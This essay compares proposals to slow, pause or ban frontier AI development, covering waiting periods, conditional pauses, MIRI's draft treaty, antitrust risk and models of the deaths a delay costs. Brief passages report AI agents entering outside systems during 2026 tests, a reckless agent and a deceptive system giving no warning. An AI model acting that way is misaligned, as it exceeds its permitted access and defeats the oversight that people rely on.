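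A badly chosen restriction can raise the risk. Suppose that superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careful company builds it and a 40% chance if a careless one does. A law that stops only the careful company doubles the risk if the careless one then builds it instead. To judge a proposal, a government needs to know what the proposal would restrict, who would check compliance, and why a catastrophe would then be less likely.

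### A slower pace

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a law for the companies at or near the frontier of AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, summarises its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal training.
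3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of employees.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models past certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

Only the last two, and the power to block in the second, slow AI development. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days and compares it to the control rods that limit the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Without a wait, each new model can immediately speed up work on its successor.

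The wait would probably gain less time than Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that it delayed superintelligence by about four months, because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates aren't independent, since both come from the same group's models. But Amodei had hoped in September to gain a year or two, and the models would have to be far off for the wait to gain that much. However, his proposal does let an agency lengthen the wait substantially.

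Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and says the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lifland calculates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. The security work may matter more than those days, because a developer's promise to go slowly doesn't bind thieves who copy its model.

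Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a motorist in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that once AI begins improving itself, it needs six more generations to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

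Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but objects to the strategy behind them, which is for Anthropic to lead the industry so that rivals copy its safety practices. He argues that leading also pushes rivals to race.

### A pause that lifts on conditions

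A conditional pause stops development at a chosen level of capability until developers meet a safety requirement. Amodei's fifth principle is one example. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another in November 2026. Under his proposal, each company would adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

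Pachocki would set the limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much better at AI research.

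The length of a conditional pause depends on what researchers learn, which suits people who don't know how hard alignment is. But someone has to decide whether a developer has reached the milestone. A company with investors waiting has a strong incentive to judge its own progress generously. An agency would be more independent, though Lifland expects it to face contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can measure this fairly easily, but a cap doesn't test whether any model is safe.

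### A prohibition

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty, published in November 2025, that would forbid its members to build superintelligence. The United States and China would join first and other countries later. The draft limits the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. Developers would need approval and monitoring to use more than 10²², and nobody could use more than 10²⁴. About 30 models had used over 10²⁵ by 2025, so the treaty would prevent companies from training new models on a scale they had reached years before. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would permit narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis.

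Verification relies on monitoring hardware. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. A technical body would track new chips from the factory, and members could demand inspections at short notice. Members could punish violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with limited cyberattacks or military strikes on the offending facilities.

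The treaty also restricts research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they think it is unavoidable because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in three years a single H100 could do what takes 16 today. In five years, a good home computer could do it, and inspectors would have to monitor people's houses.

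| | Slower pace | Conditional pause | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Amodei's waiting period | Pachocki's common limits | MIRI's draft treaty |
| What it restricts | Using a new model to improve the next | Crossing an agreed level of capability | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence |
| Who verifies | Evaluators inside companies and a government agency | Each company, unless a law requires outside checks | International inspectors and national intelligence services |
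| How it lowers risk | Safety researchers have more time with each model | Capability can't outrun monitoring | Nobody builds superintelligence while the ban holds |
| When it ends | After a fixed number of days | When monitoring reaches the milestone | When members agree that it is safe, or the treaty fails |

The prohibition would lower the risk most if it worked, but it also needs the most cooperation. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that more than 125 British lawmakers and 30 Canadian ones support its campaign to prohibit superintelligence. Neither country leads the world in AI. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposed treaty doesn't yet exist. They suggest building up to the treaty in stages, starting with limited exchanges of information between the United States and China.

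### Rivals and secret projects

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must be global. Amodei concludes from the same competition that a halt is infeasible, but he thinks democracies can slow down, because going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage.

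ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports how Amodei ranks possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. Unfortunately, the speed limit deals most directly with loss of control.

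Lifland also hopes that pausing before the negotiations would show China that the United States is serious. If Chinese leaders insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, so the United States would lose some or all of its lead but not the race. Losing that lead would still matter, because the months spent negotiating could have been used later for safety work, with more advanced models to study.

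A government might also sign a treaty and cheat. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so intelligence services could watch for unusual recruitment, and whistleblowers could report it. They accept that a covert state project might still defeat the treaty. Its chances would improve every year that governments waited, as more chips ended up in places nobody had recorded.

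Slowdowns have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when its researchers start using it, so a waiting period for internal use is hard to enforce without evaluators on site.

### Who would hold the power to stop AI

Under MIRI's draft, an executive council would make the main decisions by unanimous consent, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Governments would also monitor chips and track researchers. An authoritarian government could use such powers against its critics, and a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

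Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company builds an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. MIRI adds that states frightened of superintelligence may attack one another with or without a treaty, and that the draft treaty gives them inspections and arbitration to try first.

The comparison with a company's monopoly is a fair reply to critics who want no regulation at all, but not to those who prefer something like Amodei's law, which would restrain companies without giving two governments authority over the world's AI research. It also doesn't guarantee that the treaty's powers would lapse once the danger had passed. Still, most of these powers have precedents in nuclear arms control, and governments could narrow them by law. A voluntary conditional pause avoids state surveillance but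 leaves the decision to a handful of executives, which Karpf objects to.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Companies that try to slow down together may also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement.

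Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the competition experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

The suit shows why it matters how a slowdown comes about. Executives who promise each other to go slower are making the kind of deal that competition law exists to prevent, whatever their motives. A company that decides on its own to wait 14 days, or that obeys a statute, is not making such a deal. The legal risk is therefore a reason to prefer legislation to a private pact, but hardly a reason against slowing down.

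### A pause that ends with nothing learned

A pause may only postpone the disaster if researchers don't use the time well. Bostrom thinks they learn fastest when they can test the dangerous system itself under controlled conditions. He therefore favours moving quickly until companies can build superintelligence, then pausing briefly before they deploy it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

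Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier. Once a dangerous model exists, people can do harm just by running it, so governments would have to control how everyone uses computers as well as how they train models. The incidents of 2026 support this caution because Claude and OpenAI's agents entered outside systems during tests, which shows that a model can do damage before anyone deploys it. Bostrom's plan requires much better containment than the companies had that year.

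Bostrom's point about learning is still a problem for a long ban. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions after alignment researchers had built a record, over several years, of solving the relevant problems. Researchers who could study only old models might never build a convincing record. The draft treaty partly addresses this by letting its technical body authorise specialised training runs for safety research.

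A ban on deploying AI that allows research to continue might be the worst arrangement. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, expect investors to keep funding more powerful systems while working to overturn the ban. When the ban ended, companies would release these systems all at once, without the gradual use that might have revealed their faults, and unemployment would jump.

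### The lives that a delay costs

About 60 million people die every year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a tenth of these deaths. Delaying it by a year would then lead to six million more deaths, or about 0.07% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. Counting only those people, the delay would save as many lives on average as it loses if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points.

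The tenth is only a guess. The table gives the reduction in risk, in percentage points, that would justify delays of different lengths.

| Share of deaths that superintelligence would prevent | 1 year's delay | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 100% | 0.7 | 7.3 | 22 |

Some effective altruists have used figures from the bottom row to argue against a pause. They suppose that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance. If AI could have saved everyone who died in those years, the pause would lead to about 680 million preventable deaths, or more than 8% of the population, while lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. But if AI would have saved only a tenth of those people, pausing would be slightly better than not pausing. The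 argument depends almost entirely on what share of these deaths AI would prevent, which nobody knows.

Delaying superintelligence by a year would deprive patients of a year of its cures, even if clinical trials kept those cures from reaching them until eight years after it arrived. But existing AI can keep finding treatments during a pause, so the delay forfeits only what superintelligence would add. Patients would also get those cures only if superintelligence didn't kill everyone first, so someone who puts that risk at 50% should halve the expected loss.

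Counting deaths equally may also be misleading, because most people who die in a given year are old. If cures gave them ten more years on average, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year delay would fall from 0.07 points to about 0.02. If cures ended ageing altogether, this adjustment would disappear, because old and young people alike could otherwise live for centuries. All these figures leave out future generations, whose interests favour delay if it makes their existence more likely.

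If superintelligence prevented a tenth of deaths, Amodei's waiting period of 126 days would result in about two million more deaths. By this measure, the delay would have to lower the risk by only 0.025 percentage points to make up for them.

### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to launch, if safety research steadily makes it less dangerous. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research reduces the risk enough to outweigh the deaths during that year. The table applies his simplest timing model to a starting risk of 50% and invented rates of safety progress. It keeps his assumption that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it.

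| Fall in the remaining risk each year | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | 50% |
| 10% | After about 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | After about 4 years | 3% |
| 99% | After about 1 year | 0.5% |

The best wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If research achieves almost nothing, people die while they wait and gain very little safety, and if it succeeds quickly, there is soon no reason to wait. If the starting risk is 5%, the best wait is under ten months at any rate of progress. Anyone who advocates a pause of decades for the sake of people now alive therefore has to reject some part of this model.

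Several parts of Bostrom's argument are open to challenge. Many people would refuse a 19% risk of immediate death even for a chance of centuries more life. In his later models, which value extra years less in a very long life, the best wait is usually longer. He also finds that people's interests conflict, because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. He thinks a 50-year wait might make sense if medicine were about to cut deaths from ageing by 90% without superintelligence.

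In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is but can test it. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which supports a conditional pause more than a fixed one. Bostrom assumes the tests are rather crude, able to identify a terrible system but not to reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. He adds that tests help only if the people in charge will act on the results, and warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

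### The climber and the chalk

All these proposals assume that safety work makes a catastrophe less likely or less severe. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that it may do the opposite. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

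The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure of AI safety will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse things are expected to be.
3. Safety work raises the level of power that AI is expected to have reached by then.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people shouldn't do AI safety work. They treat it as a puzzle and discuss three kinds of reply. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't become steadily more dangerous.

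Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures depend on fallible people, who find near-perfect reliability extremely hard to achieve, while causing damage requires no precision. Even if AI increases safety and danger equally, safety will sometimes fall behind, and a single lapse could be catastrophic.

A second reply is that we could make failures less harmful, for example by limiting which systems an AI can reach, as a net protects a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues object that the same fallible people have to build the nets, and that nobody can undo a death. They concede that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, both prevent falls and make them less severe.

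The last reply looks beyond the first failure, and the argument seems weakest here. Suppose that without safety work AI kills 10,000 people in 2028, and that with it the first disaster comes in 2032 and kills everyone. Safety work was a terrible mistake if the 2028 deaths would have led governments to ban the technology. If governments would have let development continue, the 2032 disaster happens either way, and safety work at least saves the 10,000. So the argument depends heavily on whether a smaller disaster would prevent the larger one.

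Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that anyone can rely on an AI accident to win support for a slowdown or ban. Companies may describe an accident as a fixable glitch, a near-catastrophe may come too late, and a deceptive system may give no warning. Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that letting people die to win that support is permissible. Instead, they propose letting rapid automation provoke a workers' movement against AI, but admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power and make cooperation harder.

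The argument is more convincing against some kinds of safety work than others. Training a chatbot to be reliably helpful makes it easier to sell, and the revenue pays for a more powerful model, so this work can increase the danger. An evaluator who can order a company to stop is more likely to reduce it. Failure is supposed to be certain because AI keeps getting more powerful, and a halt would remove that reason. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument might support a ban on some kinds of AI research, so it is a much stronger objection to Amodei's strategy than to MIRI's.

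### Resilience and measures that suit many estimates

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will depend largely on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

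Resilience means that an attack or accident does less damage. Hospitals that can work without their computers will treat more patients during a cyberattack, and a city that monitors its sewage for new viruses can respond earlier to an engineered one. These measures are useful even if superintelligence is never built, and they don't delay cures.

Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience is enough. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may remain much cheaper to use than to defend against, and attackers may get powerful AI before defenders have repaired their systems. A superintelligence might also invent threats that nobody has prepared for. This is a strong objection to relying on resilience alone but a weak one to funding it. Better defences might also give people time to shut down a reckless agent of the kind seen in 2026.

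Whether a long delay is worthwhile depends on how high the risk is. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of deaths, a one-year delay must remove about 73% of a 0.1% risk to be worthwhile, but only 1.5% of a 5% risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore reasonably oppose a delay that someone who puts it at 5% can reasonably support.

Other measures are sensible on either estimate because they cost little and cause little delay. They include better security for models, prompt reports of serious incidents, outside evaluators, protection for whistleblowers, defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, and a register of large chip clusters. With the register, a government that later decided on a halt would know where to send inspectors. If a halt was never needed, the government would have lost only the cost of keeping records. MIRI's path to a treaty begins with steps like these,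 along with research on verification and direct contact between American and Chinese officials.
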